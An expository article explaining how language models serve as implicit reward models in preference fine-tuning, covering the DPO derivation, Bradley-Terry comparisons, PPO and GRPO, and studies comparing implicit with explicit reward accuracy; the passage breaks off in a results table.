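# Language models as implicit reward models in fine-tuning on preferences and feedback

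## Policies, reward models and kinds of feedback

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Developers first train it on a very large body of text, then fine-tune it by adjusting its weights, the numbers inside the network, until it answers questions and follows instructions in a way people find useful. Much of this fine-tuning uses feedback about the model's answers, such as when a person prefers one answer to another, a program fails its tests, or a user complains.

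Training usually needs that feedback as a numerical reward for each answer. Most developers have trained a second network to produce this reward. They can also compute it from the language model's own probabilities, by measuring how much more probable the answer is under one version of the model than under another. Researchers call this an implicit reward. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues used implicit rewards in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) to train models on human preferences without a separate reward network. In 2026, several groups obtained similar scores from a single model by adding feedback to its prompt.

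### The probability of an answer

A model writes an answer one token at a time, so the probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with the earlier tokens in place. Logarithms turn the product into a sum:

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response, $y_t$ is its token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ is everything before that token. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) illustrates generation with the prompt "The color of the sky". Suppose the model continues with "is", "blue" and an end-of-text token, with probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9 (invented figures). The response then has probability 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.36, and its natural log-probability is −0.22 − 0.69 − 0.11 = −1.02.

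Suppose a second version of the model gives "blue" a probability of 0.8 and the other two tokens the same probabilities as before. The answer's log-probability rises to −0.55. The difference, 0.47, is the log ratio of the answer between the two versions, and it comes entirely from "blue".

A response's plain log-probability is a poor measure of quality because each additional token can only lower it, so a correct two-page proof would score lower than "I don't know". Subtracting the response's log-probability under another version of the model removes much of what the two versions share, including a good part of this length penalty. The result measures how the two versions differ, so it measures quality only if that difference is related to quality.

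The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. A policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. In Sun and van der Schaar's account, the language model is the policy, the situation is the text so far, and the action is the next token, which is then appended to the text. A conversation has no score like that of a board game, so developers have to build the reward from data. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains that, in practice, they usually treat the complete response as one action and give it one reward at the end.

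A reference model is a fixed or slowly updated model with which they compare the policy, most often a frozen copy of the policy from just before the current stage of training. The standard measure of how far the two have drifted apart is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

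The KL divergence is the log ratio averaged over responses that the policy itself produces. A KL penalty multiplies this average by a coefficient $\beta$ and subtracts the result from the reward, so a larger $\beta$ holds the policy closer to its starting point. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. A learned reward is accurate only near the kind of text on which it was fitted, and without a restraint the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites the recent GLM-4.5 and Olmo models as examples of developers leaving the penalty out.

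### From comparisons to a trained policy

The standard pipeline starts from preference pairs. A preference pair consists of two responses to one prompt, with a mark on the better one. To get from marks to rewards, developers assume the Bradley-Terry model, which says that the chance of preferring response $y_1$ to response $y_2$ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

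If two responses have equal rewards, each has a one-half chance of being preferred. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73 per cent chance, and one whose reward is higher by 2 has an 88 per cent chance. Adding the same constant to both rewards doesn't change these probabilities, so comparisons don't determine a zero point, and a reward of 3 on one prompt cannot safely be compared with a reward of 3 on another.

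OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022, whose methods the company later used for ChatGPT, is the usual reference case. According to Lambert, its developers fine-tuned a base model on roughly 10,000 examples of good answers, trained a reward model with comparisons on 33,000 prompts, and then optimised the policy on 31,000 prompts. Annotators ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. These pairs overlap heavily, and the reward model overfitted when the developers shuffled them into the data as if they were independent, so they grouped each prompt's pairs together instead.

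The reward model in this pipeline is an explicit one. It starts as a copy of a language model. Inside any such model, the network condenses the text into a vector, its hidden representation, and a final layer converts that vector into probabilities for the next token. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, describe the small change that makes a reward model of it: a linear head, which is a single list of trainable coefficients $u$, multiplies the hidden representation $h_{x,y}$ of prompt and response and returns one number, $r(x,y) = \langle u, h_{x,y} \rangle$. Training lowers the loss

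$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$$

where $y^+$ is the preferred response and $y^-$ the rejected one. If the model already puts the preferred response 2 points ahead, the loss is 0.13. With the order reversed it is 2.13, and the correction to the weights is correspondingly larger.

Annotators often rate how strongly they prefer a response, sometimes on an eight-point scale, but developers generally reduce the rating to better or worse before training, which discards the strength of the preference. Lambert notes that Meta included preference strength in the loss for Llama 2 and removed it for Llama 3 after the benefit had shrunk.

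With the reward model finished, the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and training seeks the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Sampled text consists of discrete tokens, so we cannot differentiate the reward directly through it. Policy-gradient methods instead sample a response, compute the change in weights that would make it more probable, and scale that change by the advantage, which measures how much better the response did than the policy's average. A negative advantage makes the response less probable. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm used in the early systems, estimates the average with another large network, so it uses four in total: the policy, reference model, reward model and value function.

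Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced, drops the value function. It samples a group of responses to one prompt and computes each response's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from that response's reward. If two of eight programs pass their tests and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0, the mean is 0.25, so the two successes get an advantage of 0.75 and the six failures get −0.25. DeepSeek's version also divides by the group's standard deviation, but many later users skip this step. GRPO takes less compute than methods that train a value function, but it is crude. Every token in a response gets the same advantage, even if only one line of the program is faulty. When all eight responses succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to training. For a policy that succeeds nine times in ten, this happens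 in 43 per cent of groups of eight.

### Kinds of feedback

Preference pairs are only one form in which a verdict on an answer can arrive.

- A comparison: Lambert describes a prompt for a short poem about a goldfish in which each sentence must start with the letter g. A poem that obeys goes into the pair as the better response, and one written without the constraint as the worse.
- A single rating: a user marks one answer as good or bad, with no second answer beside it. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) is a training method for labels of this sort.
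- A pass or fail: a program meets its unit tests or it doesn't, a sum matches the known result or it doesn't.
- A written comment: Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, asked a model for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. It wrote one that counts up to and including n. The comment was "Don't include n." Error messages belong here as well, such as a report of a division by zero with the line number and the input that caused it.
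- A correction: somebody, or the model itself, supplies the repaired function. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, have the model produce a second attempt after a critique and use that attempt to train the model's first answers.
- A user's next message: in an example from Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, a user wants YES or NO to the question whether water is wet, gets a full sentence, and replies "I said YES or NO only."

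Song and colleagues order these kinds of feedback by how much they convey. A pass or a preference label carries one bit per response. A full demonstration carries a whole solution but is expensive to collect. A comment falls between them, since it can locate an error or name the rule that the answer broke. The last kind on the list, the user's next message, costs nothing to collect but is sometimes missing. Kleine Buening and colleagues report that about 6,000 of the roughly 20,000 conversations in the WildFeedback collection stop after one answer, and so contain no reaction. When there is a next message, it has no label to mark it as a complaint, a thank-you or a change of subject.

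The usefulness of feedback depends on more than its length. *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (Kara and Ersoy, 2026) compared training a model on pass-or-fail rewards, reference solutions and critiques that followed its reasoning step by step. The critiques gave the largest gains, ahead of the complete solutions.

The standard reward model can directly use very little on this list. Its loss takes pairs, so someone must turn a sentence such as "Don't include n" into a ranking before the model can train on it. A language model's prompt, by contrast, can include any text.

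### Implicit rewards and judges

An implicit reward is a score for a response, computed from a log ratio of language-model probabilities without a scoring head or a verdict from the model. Rafailov and colleagues coined the term for the ratio between a trained policy and its reference model. The same calculation works for any two language-model distributions that assign probabilities to the same response.

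Implicit rewards are easily confused with scores that a language model gives when prompted for them. In LLM-as-a-judge, the prompt contains a question, two answers and instructions for comparing them, and the model writes an explanation, then picks one answer or declares a tie. A generative reward model can omit the explanation. The model is asked whether a response is good, and the probability it assigns to the word "Yes" is used as the reward.

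The judge takes the response as part of its input, and the score is the probability of a word about the response, such as "Yes". An implicit reward instead uses the probabilities of the response's own tokens, which are "is" and "blue" if the answer is "is blue".

A judge needs only one distribution, whereas an implicit reward needs two. The judge's score depends on the wording of the question and on whether the model can recognise a good answer when asked. An implicit reward can be split into one contribution per token, which a single "Yes" cannot. Razin and colleagues point out that raising the implicit reward of a response means raising the probability that the model generates it, since the reference model stays fixed, whereas teaching a judge to say "Yes" to a response need not make the model more likely to generate it. They therefore class the "Yes" method as a variant of the explicit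 reward model, and found that their main conclusions about linear heads also held for it.

As for the two distributions, they can differ in their weights or in their prompt. In the first case the prompt stays the same, and the comparison is between a model after training and its reference:

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, derives this score from the KL-penalised objective above and fits it to preference pairs. In the second case one set of weights does both jobs, and only one of the two prompts includes the feedback $f$:

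$$\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x, f)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}$$

Hübotter and colleagues call the model with feedback in its prompt a self-teacher. It recomputes the probabilities of the original answer and doesn't write a new one. Earlier hindsight methods also put feedback into the prompt, but they trained the model to produce the output that matched the feedback and did not compare two sets of probabilities.

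When DPO starts, the policy and reference are normally the same model, so every log ratio is zero and the implicit reward does not distinguish good answers from bad ones until training changes the policy's weights. If the difference is in the prompt instead, a model can produce scores before it has been trained on the feedback, but only to the extent that it can use a comment in its prompt. Hübotter and colleagues found that the gains from their method grew with model size, and they suggest this is because larger models are better at learning from what is in the prompt.

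## How direct preference optimisation makes the policy its own reward model

The standard pipeline first trains a reward model, then searches for the policy with the highest reward after the KL penalty. For any given reward, an exact formula gives the best policy in terms of the reward and the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged this formula to express the reward in terms of the policy. Developers can put that expression into the reward model's loss and train the policy on preference pairs in one stage.

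### From reward to policy and back

For one prompt $x$, the objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\Big[ r(x,y) - \beta\,\big(\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big) \Big]$$

The KL penalty can go inside the average because it is itself an average of the log ratio over the policy's responses. Dividing by $\beta$ and reversing the sign turns the maximum into a minimum:

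$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[ \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} \right]$$

Since $r/\beta$ equals $\log \exp(r/\beta)$, it can move into the denominator of the log ratio, which becomes $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(r/\beta)$. This product doesn't generally sum to 1 over all responses, so it isn't yet a probability distribution. Dividing it by its own sum, $Z(x)$, makes it one:

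$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'} \exp\big(r(x,y')/\beta\big)\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)$$

The quantity to minimise is now

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$$

$Z(x)$ depends on the prompt, the reward and the reference model, and training the policy cannot change it. A KL divergence is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise, so the minimum is at $\pi = \pi^*$.

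The best policy is therefore the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and then rescaled. Suppose the reference model gives a bland answer with probability 0.9 and a helpful one with probability 0.1, the rewards are 0 and 0.3, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The helpful answer's weight grows by a factor of $\exp(3)$, about 20, to 2.01, while the bland answer's stays at 0.9. Rescaling gives final probabilities of 0.69 for the helpful answer and 0.31 for the bland one. With a $\beta$ of 1, the factor would be only 1.35, and the helpful answer's probability would rise to 0.13.

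Rafailov and colleagues credit this solution to earlier work on reinforcement learning, including a 2007 paper by Peters and Schaal on robot control. The solution is hard to use directly with language models because $Z(x)$ sums over every possible response. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about $10^{470}$ possible responses of 100 tokens.

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward:

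$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

In the example, the first term is −0.107 for the bland answer and 0.193 for the helpful one. The second term is 0.107 for both, and adding it restores the original rewards of 0 and 0.3.

Nobody can compute the second term for a real model, but it is the same for every response to a prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so the term cancels:

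$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\!\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)} \right)$$

DPO replaces the unknown $\pi^*$ with the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ and looks for the weights that make the annotators' recorded choices most probable. For a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$, the loss is

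$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\Big( \beta\big[\log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)\big] - \beta\big[\log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)\big] \Big)$$

averaged over the preference pairs. This is the loss of an explicit reward model with the implicit reward in place of the output of the linear head. Rafailov and colleagues derived a version for rankings of more than two answers in the same way.

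Each pair requires four log-probabilities, two for each response, one under the policy and one under the reference model. The policy doesn't have to generate any text during training. Rafailov and colleagues used a $\beta$ of 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation, with a batch size of 64. Ideally, the reference model is the one that produced the responses in the dataset. When that model isn't available, they fine-tune another model on the preferred responses and use it as the reference, so that the responses are at least fairly typical of it.

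### One pair, and what the gradient does to it

Suppose a preferred answer has a log-probability of −42 under the policy and −45 under the reference model, so its log ratio is 3. A rejected answer has −50 and −47, so its log ratio is −3. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the implicit rewards are 0.3 and −0.3, the modelled probability that an annotator picks the preferred answer is $\sigma(0.6) = 0.646$, and the loss is 0.437. At the start of training, when the policy and reference model were identical, the probability was 0.5 and the loss was 0.693.

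The policy has changed a lot for this modest gain. The preferred answer is now about 20 times as probable as it was, and the rejected answer is about a twentieth as probable. To reach a modelled preference of 88 per cent, the two log ratios would have to differ by 20. With a $\beta$ of 0.5, a difference of 4 would be enough. A small $\beta$ thus has the same effect here as in the original objective, where it reduces the penalty for moving away from the reference model.

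Training follows the gradient of the loss, which tells the optimiser how to change the weights. Writing $\hat r_\theta$ for the implicit reward, the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y^-) - \hat r_\theta(x,y^+)\big)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)\big]$$

The bracketed term sets the direction of the change, raising the probability of the preferred answer and lowering that of the rejected one. The factor in front sets the size of the change. It is large when the implicit reward ranks the pair in the wrong order and shrinks as the ranking improves. For the pair above, the sigmoid factor has fallen from 0.5 to 0.354. If the policy had ranked the two answers in the opposite order by the same margin, the factor would be 0.646. A mislabelled pair therefore also gets a large weight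 when the implicit reward contradicts its label.

The reference model affects the gradient only through this weight, because its probabilities are constants and drop out of the bracket. Rafailov and colleagues also tried unlikelihood training, a simpler baseline that raises the probability of preferred answers and lowers that of rejected ones without the weight. On summarisation it produced strings such as "girl when when when when", because nothing limited how far training could lower the probability of rejected answers. The DPO weight shrinks as the gap grows, but it controls only the gap, so both answers can still become less probable.

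### Which rewards count as the same

Because comparisons leave each prompt's zero point open, Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + f(x)$$

Equivalent rewards give the same preference probabilities, because $f(x)$ cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from the other's. They also give the same best policy under the KL-penalised objective, because the factor $\exp(f(x)/\beta)$ appears in the numerator and in every term of $Z(x)$, so it cancels. Recovering any reward in the right equivalence class is therefore enough for training a policy.

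By the representation theorem for direct preference optimisation, each class of equivalent rewards contains exactly one reward of the form $\beta \log (\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, provided that the reference model gives every response a probability above zero. Subtracting $\beta \log Z(x)$ from any reward in the class gives this reward. It is unique because, if two policies had implicit rewards that differed by a function $f(x)$ of the prompt alone, one policy would be the other multiplied by $\exp(f(x)/\beta)$ on every response. Each policy's probabilities must sum to 1, so this factor must be 1 and $f(x)$ must be zero.

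Writing the reward as a log ratio thus doesn't restrict which preferences DPO can represent, at least for a policy that can take any form. It does fix the zero point, through the requirement

$$\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right) = 1$$

This zero does not depend on how good the answers are. Suppose one prompt has two excellent answers with true rewards of 10 and 10.3, and another has two poor ones with true rewards of 0 and 0.3. If the reference probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1 in both cases, the implicit rewards are −0.107 and 0.193 for both prompts. An implicit reward of 0.193 therefore means that the best policy gives this answer more often than the reference model does, not that the answer is good.

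Rafailov and colleagues also use $\beta \log Z(x)$ to explain part of PPO's instability. Subtracting this term from the reward leaves the best policy unchanged but can make the policy-gradient estimates much less noisy. PPO has to approximate this term with a learned value function or with the reward of a human-written answer. DPO needs neither because its reward already excludes the term.

### Is the model "secretly a reward model"?

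The DPO paper's subtitle, *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*, is algebraically true of any policy $\pi$ that can produce the same responses as its reference model. If we define the reward as $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, then $Z(x)$ is the sum of the policy's own probabilities, which is 1, and $\pi$ is the best policy for that reward. This holds even for a model fine-tuned to write spam, whose reward favours spam, and for a model with random noise added to its weights.

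The formula alone gives no reason to think that an implicit reward measures what people want. Evidence for that has to come from the training data and from checking that the ranking holds on new answers. The same is true of explicit reward models, because a linear head with random coefficients also returns a number for every answer. Sun and van der Schaar place both methods under inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an objective from recorded behaviour or choices, and they stress that the inferred reward is not unique. With DPO, a single trained model has many implicit rewards. Doubling $\beta$ doubles the reward for every answer, and using an earlier checkpoint as the reference adds in whatever the intermediate training changed.

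Even a perfect fit to the preference data can give the wrong reward when annotators differ. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) proves that DPO and reward-model training still yield the same policy in this case, but generally not the one with the highest average utility. Suppose 60 per cent of annotators prefer answer A by 2 points and the other 40 per cent prefer B by 4 points. B is better by 0.4 points on average. But if each annotator follows the Bradley-Terry model, A wins 54 per cent of the pooled comparisons, and its fitted reward is 0.14 higher than B's.

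A model can also rank two answers correctly as a reward model and still be more likely to give the worse one. The formula for the best policy implies

$$\log \frac{\pi^*(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi^*(y^- \mid x)} = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)} + \frac{r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)}{\beta}$$

Suppose the preferred answer's reward is 0.6 higher and $\beta$ is 0.1, so the last term is 6. If the rejected answer's log-probability is 8 higher than the preferred answer's under the reference model, it is still 2 higher under the best policy, which makes the rejected answer about seven times as probable. The loss on this pair is 0.437, as in the earlier example. A gap of 8 can easily arise from length alone. If each token lowers an answer's log-probability by 0.5, a preferred answer that is 16 tokens longer starts out 8 behind.

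Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue from this equation that DPO and reward-model training optimise the same objective only if the best policy gives every preferred answer the higher probability, so the equivalence would fail on the pair above. I think this goes too far, because the step from rewards to log ratios is an identity that holds whichever answer the best policy favours. Yang and colleagues note that reward-model training also ends with a policy that favours the rejected answer here. Their algebra does reveal a weakness in the objective that both methods share. If the reference model favours a rejected answer strongly enough, the trained policy can still favour it. They propose adding constraints to the objective to prevent this.

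### When DPO and reward-model training reach the same policy

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove that the two methods give the same policy when the reward model and the policy's log ratios can express the same set of rewards, both methods reach their optimum, and the policy network can represent the best solution to the DPO loss. Both methods also use the Bradley-Terry model. If people's choices don't follow that model, the two methods can still agree, as they do when annotators differ, but their shared reward may be wrong.

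The preference data must also cover the answers the policy could end up giving. Suppose the reference model gives answers A, B and C probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and annotators have compared only A with B. If A's reward is 0.3 higher than B's and $\beta$ is 0.1, the DPO loss is lowest when A is about 20 times as probable as B. Probabilities of 0.80, 0.04 and 0.16 meet this condition, but so do 0.10, 0.005 and 0.895, which make the model answer C about 90% of the time even though no annotator has compared C with anything.

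*The Importance of Online Data* (2024) attributes a difference between DPO and online training to this gap. In the second stage of the standard pipeline, the policy generates its own responses, so the KL penalty reflects a shift towards C. Before multiplying by $\beta$, the penalty is 0.43 for the first set of probabilities and 1.18 for the second, while the DPO loss is the same for both. Online sampling doesn't fully solve the problem, because the reward model's score for C is a guess and may be too high.

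The theorem of Swamy and colleagues concerns the set of best solutions, and it holds however little data there is. If the data contain only A and B, that set includes a policy for every possible reward of C, so two training procedures can still produce different policies from that set.

The derivation allows the policy to be any distribution, so it is easy to overlook the requirement that the policy can represent the solution. A real network has far fewer weights than there are possible responses, so it can't represent every distribution. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that when the network can't represent the solution, DPO finds the closest reward that the network can express, where "closest" depends on how often each pair of responses appears in the data.

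Their example has three answers with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and a policy with a single adjustable number $\theta$. The probabilities are proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, so all three are equal at $\theta = 0$. Raising $\theta$ favours the first answer at the expense of the second, which is the best. If nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third answers, people prefer the first, and the policy can fit this only by raising $\theta$. With a $\beta$ of 10, $\theta$ ends up near 0.1 and the probabilities near 0.37, 0.30 and 0.33. The policy now favours the first answer, which is only the second best, and its average reward has dropped from 2 to 1.97.

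No number of extra comparisons in the same proportions would help. An explicit reward model that can represent all three rewards would learn that the second answer is best, and the second stage would then lower $\theta$. Gopalan and colleagues have shown that the failure is possible with clean data. But the example has only one adjustable number, so it doesn't show how badly a network with billions of weights is affected.

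Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, work out whether RLHF or DPO performs better when the reward model, the policy or both are too limited. They measure performance by the true reward minus the KL penalty and assume unlimited data and perfect optimisation.

| | Policy network can represent the best policy | Policy network cannot |
|---|---|---|
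| Reward model can represent the true reward | Both reach the best policy | Reward-model training is at least as good |
| Reward model cannot | DPO is at least as good | Either can win |

They tested this on GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), using an existing harmlessness classifier as the true reward. When they froze the first half of the policy's layers and gave the standard pipeline the true reward, the pipeline beat online DPO, which collects fresh pairs during training. When they trained only the last layers of the reward model and left the policy unrestricted, DPO did better. These are small experiments with artificial limits, but both results match the table.

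Developers often have reason to expect the upper right cell. For InstructGPT, OpenAI paired a 6-billion-parameter reward model with a 175-billion-parameter policy, and Shi and colleagues argue that the policy needs to be the larger network. A reward model only has to score a finished answer, whereas DPO has to set the probability of each token based on everything the model might write after it, which is a more complicated function even when the reward is simple.

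Because of the same complication, DPO needs more data than an explicit reward model. Shi and colleagues construct a task with two-token answers, in which the reward for the first token depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. With $n$ comparisons, the explicit reward model's error shrinks in proportion to $k \log d / n$, and DPO's in proportion to $d/n$. If 10 of 1,000 features are relevant, the numerators are 69 and 1,000, ignoring constant factors. The explicit model's better rate requires an estimator that takes a lot of computation, and the practical alternative has a weaker guarantee.

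Finally, the formula describes the result of training to completion, but real runs stop earlier. For a pair with a single label, the loss keeps falling as the reward difference grows and never reaches a minimum, so the result depends on when the developer stops training.

### The 2023 experiments

Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with PPO on three tasks, using models of up to 6 billion parameters. Those models are small by current standards, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

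In the sentiment task, GPT-2 Large had to continue the opening of a film review in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier served as the true reward. The researchers sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings and used the classifier to label the six resulting pairs per opening. Over 22 training runs with different settings, they plotted the average true reward against the KL divergence from the reference model. DPO earned more reward than PPO at every level of divergence, even when PPO trained on the classifier's own scores instead of a learned reward.

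The summarisation experiment used Reddit posts and GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and GPT-4 compared each summary with one written by a person. DPO won about 61 per cent of these comparisons and PPO 57 per cent, each at its best sampling temperature (the setting for how random the output is). PPO's win rate fell much faster than DPO's at higher temperatures. On news articles, which neither policy had seen in preference training, DPO won 36 per cent of comparisons with human summaries and PPO 26 per cent.

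The researchers also recruited 25 volunteers, mostly Stanford students and recent graduates, who preferred the DPO summary to the PPO one in 58 per cent of 272 judgements. If the judgements were independent, the margin of error would be about 6 points either way. GPT-4 preferred the DPO summary 54 per cent of the time when the prompt asked for a concise summary, but 47 per cent of the time with a simpler prompt, under which it tended to favour longer and more repetitive summaries. A 4-point lead over PPO, judged by GPT-4 alone, is therefore weak evidence that DPO is better.

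The dialogue task used Pythia-2.8B and the Anthropic Helpful and Harmless dataset of 170,000 conversations. DPO was the only computationally efficient method whose answers beat the preferred answers in the test data, according to GPT-4. It did about as well as or better than sampling 128 answers and keeping the one that a reward model scored highest. There was no proper comparison with PPO, because the only PPO model the researchers had for this task did no better than the base model. GPT-4 also made some odd decisions. When asked for 7 plus 2, the DPO model answered nine and then rambled, and GPT-4 preferred the dataset's answer of 11.

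Shi and colleagues place DPO's win in these experiments in the lower left cell of their table, because the reward model for the sentiment task was a GPT-2 Large trained for only three epochs. That may explain part of the gap, but it cannot explain why PPO still lost in the runs where it was trained on the true reward. Those runs suggest a problem with the PPO optimisation itself. Sun and van der Schaar cite later studies in which carefully tuned PPO beat DPO, though they still consider DPO more stable and easier to tune.

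Swamy and colleagues likewise report that two-stage online training has usually performed better in academic, industrial and open-source comparisons. They find this puzzling, since a reward model trained on the preference data cannot contain more information about people's preferences than the data do. The explanation they find most support for is that judging an answer is often simpler than producing one. Learning a good reward model may therefore take fewer comparisons than learning a good policy directly, even if the two networks are the same size.

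## How well implicit rewards rank answers compared with explicit reward models

Researchers usually test a reward model on preference pairs that they kept out of its training. The model scores both answers in each pair, and its accuracy is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer scores higher, with half credit for a tie:

$$\mathrm{acc}(r) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(x,y^+,y^-)\in S}\Big(\mathbb{1}\big[r(x,y^+)>r(x,y^-)\big]+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{1}\big[r(x,y^+)=r(x,y^-)\big]\Big)$$

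Here $S$ is the set of test pairs, and $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. A model that ranks 150 of 200 pairs correctly and ties on 4 has an accuracy of 76 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

Accuracy depends only on which of the two answers scores higher, so it can be used to compare implicit and explicit rewards whatever their scale or zero point. Noisy labels keep even a perfect reward model below 100 per cent accuracy. If annotators choose the better answer 73 per cent of the time, the true reward will agree with their labels 73 per cent of the time.

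### Familiar and unfamiliar data

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) made the first systematic comparison in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. They trained each of three language models (Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B) both as an explicit reward model and with DPO, on each of three datasets. The datasets were Anthropic's helpful and harmless conversations; votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots; and UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 picks the better answer. They tested each model on held-out pairs from the dataset it was trained on and on pairs from five other datasets, including summaries and answers researched on the web.

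On the dataset a model was trained on, implicit and explicit rewards both averaged about 77 per cent accuracy, and the explicit model was ahead in 52 per cent of the runs. On the other datasets, the explicit model was ahead in over 90 per cent of the runs and averaged 66.3 per cent accuracy, against 63.5 per cent for the implicit reward.

Two further experiments with Gemma-2B each changed one thing. In one, the models learned from summaries of Reddit posts and then ranked summaries of news articles. In the other, the prompts still came from UltraFeedback, but versions of Llama 3 8B wrote new answers. The explicit model did better in both. Across all five settings (three training datasets and these two changes), the implicit reward's accuracy on unfamiliar data was 3 points lower on average and 7 points lower at most.

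A loss of 3 points is modest, and there were exceptions. With Gemma-2B, the implicit reward was ahead by up to 1.3 points in 4 of the 15 pairings of a training set with an unfamiliar test set. Lin and colleagues tuned the two methods separately, training the explicit models for one pass through the data and the DPO models for two passes at a fifth of the learning rate. This is a fair way to compare the methods as developers would use them, but the gap could come from the training settings as well as the form of the reward.

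### Identical training with two forms of reward

Razin and colleagues removed this uncertainty by starting both reward models from the same language model and training them on the same pairs, with the same loss, learning rate and number of passes. The explicit model computed its reward with a linear head, and the implicit model computed it from the log ratio. They repeated this with three random seeds for each of six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, so each test set yielded 18 comparisons.

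In the main experiment, the models trained on 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. The first test set was 200 ordinary held-out pairs. For further test sets, GPT-4.1 paraphrased the answers in those pairs, or translated them into French or Spanish, to change the tokens but keep the meaning. The researchers checked 40 of the paraphrases by hand and found that one had changed the meaning. Three more test sets covered mathematics and code, which are new domains for a model trained on chat. The table gives the average accuracies and the number of comparisons each kind of reward won, counting differences of up to one point as ties.

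| Test set | Explicit | Implicit | Explicit ahead / tie / implicit ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, ordinary | 75.2% | 64.6% | 18 / 0 / 0 |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% | 18 / 0 / 0 |
| UltraFeedback, French | 64.5% | 61.6% | 13 / 3 / 2 |
| UltraFeedback, Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% | 16 / 2 / 0 |
| RewardBench, mathematics | 51.3% | 73.7% | 4 / 0 / 14 |
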